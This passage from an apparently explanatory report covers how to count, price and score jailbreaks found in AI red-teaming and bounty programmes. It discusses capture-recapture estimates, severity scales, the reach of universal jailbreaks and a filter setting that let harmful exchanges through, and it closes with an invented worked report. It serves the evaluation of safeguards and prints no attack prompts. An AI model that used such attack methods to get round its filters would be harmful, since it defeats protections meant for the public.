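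One security engineer had relied on such prompts and was frustrated by the change. After several discussions with the panel, the engineer produced more general demonstrations and won two $500 bounties and another $1,000 for the best body of work. The stricter rule reduced the number of rewarded jailbreaks and improved the evidence for each.

Many different reports also resulted, directly or indirectly, from one filter setting. When OLMo's filter detected a harmful exchange, it prompted the model again with instructions to refuse, but this did not guarantee a refusal. The organisers hadn't intended the setting to be so permissive. Changing it might have resolved many of the reports, but participants couldn't have known this because they had no access to the details.

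McGregor and colleagues recommend a public list of accepted reports, partly to spare judges the work of explaining and removing duplicates. The list would help honest participants avoid repetition, but it would also give everyone the same ideas. An organiser who wants to estimate how many strategies remain undiscovered should keep the list private until the exercise ends.

Other programmes reserve the main prize for the first finder. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels of its public demonstration and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later decided to pay the other two successful participants too, for a total of $55,000. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI programme for GPT-5.5. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got answers to all five biology questions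 from a new chat, and smaller awards for partial results.

First-finder prizes save money, but they give the second person to find a strategy little reason to report it, which removes the data on repeat discoveries that Chao2 and capture-recapture need. Organisers can avoid this by paying a small amount for independent duplicates and recording each one under the strategy it repeats. They should also record where the idea came from, because the person reporting a strategy may not have invented it. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public platforms.

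A single report may also contain several attacks. An organiser can pay for the report as a whole, but counting it as one jailbreak would hide the other attacks. The organiser could split the report into attacks that can be fixed separately, as the CVE Program does for software flaws. If the attacks can't be fixed separately, the organiser could still record each strategy in the report.

### Reach, severity and reproducibility

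If a harmful project needs detailed answers to ten questions, one universal jailbreak may supply them all. Five narrow jailbreaks that answer the same two questions leave eight unanswered, but ten that each answer a different question could together do as much as the universal one. A report should therefore give how many requests each strategy unlocks and how many the strategies unlock between them.

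A jailbreak that works on only some questions is less useful for a project with many steps. Based on their best participant's result, Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Severity also depends on what attackers could do without the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in 2026, scores a jailbreak on four things:

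- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0 whatever its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would now get level 0.

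Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one jailbreak at level 4 is as serious as 125 at level 1. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (2026) reports severity instead of a count, stating that the company found no evidence of a jailbreak at the top level, "critical". That finding is compatible with any number of jailbreaks at the level below.

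A jailbreak's severity can also change with the model, since an attack that yields poor answers from one model may yield good ones from its successor. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks chosen for broad coverage of realistic techniques. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost only 7.7%.

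Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, and the other nine use techniques such as role play and prompt injection, so grouping all the ciphers together would leave at most ten strategies. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's current biology filter, but one automated attack did so at least 92% of the time. A single run of that attack produced 135 different prompt prefixes, which the researchers sensibly treat as one jailbreak.

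Some researchers combine such properties into one score. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, rate each flaw from 1 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Severity has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. Their automated system found 47 flaws in gpt-oss-20b, and 21 scored at least 7, which they call high-severity. But a flaw with the maximum severity and reproducibility that is narrow and already known scores only

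0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.4,

so it would miss the high-severity group. Reporting the four ratings separately avoids this.

The same study shows why a total needs a breakdown by category. Without a rule that made it search all six categories of flaw, the system still found 44 flaws, but in only two categories.

### A worked report

The following report describes an invented exercise with a model and its filters.

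| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | one named version of the model and its filters, unchanged throughout |
| Requests | 40, all on cybersecurity |
| Attackers | 38 active participants, 1,200 hours, no automated tools |
| Payment | per strategy, with a smaller sum for independent duplicates |
| Attempts, submissions, successes | 24,000; 900; 310 |
| Judge | a language model; in a human check, it missed 10% of successes and accepted 2% of failures |
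| Distinct texts | 240, ignoring capitals and spacing |
| Templates | 52 |
| Strategies | 9, from a published list; two people labelled each success, with a kappa of 0.78 |
| Attacks with several strategies | counted under each strategy |
| Who found them | 4 strategies by one participant, 2 by two, 3 by more |
| Reach | 1 strategy worked on at least 30 requests, 3 on 5 to 29, and 5 on fewer than 5; together they covered 34 |
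| Severity | 1 high, 2 medium, 6 low, on a published scale |
| Reproducibility | best prompt for each strategy rerun 20 times; success rates from 10% to 85% |
| Repairs | 2; the first stopped 5 strategies and the second another 3 |
| Side effects | refusals of similar harmless requests rose from 2% to 4% |
| Attacks after the repairs | 100 more hours, 1 new strategy |
| Known jailbreaks from elsewhere | 1 universal jailbreak by outside specialists, not in the 9 |

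A fair summary would be that 38 people found nine strategies in 24,000 attempts, one of the strategies worked on most requests, and two repairs stopped eight of the nine. The summary should also include the outside specialists' jailbreak, because it is a second universal jailbreak that nobody in the exercise found.

The judge's error rates affect the count of strategies, because they imply that about 11 of the 310 accepted successes are probably mistakes. Four strategies came from one participant each, so someone should read their successes by hand before counting those strategies. If all four are real, the Chao2 estimate is about 13 strategies in total.

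Suppose a later version of the model faces only 12,000 attempts and six strategies succeed. The developer can't call that an improvement on the earlier nine without first using rarefaction to compare the two counts at an equal number of attempts.
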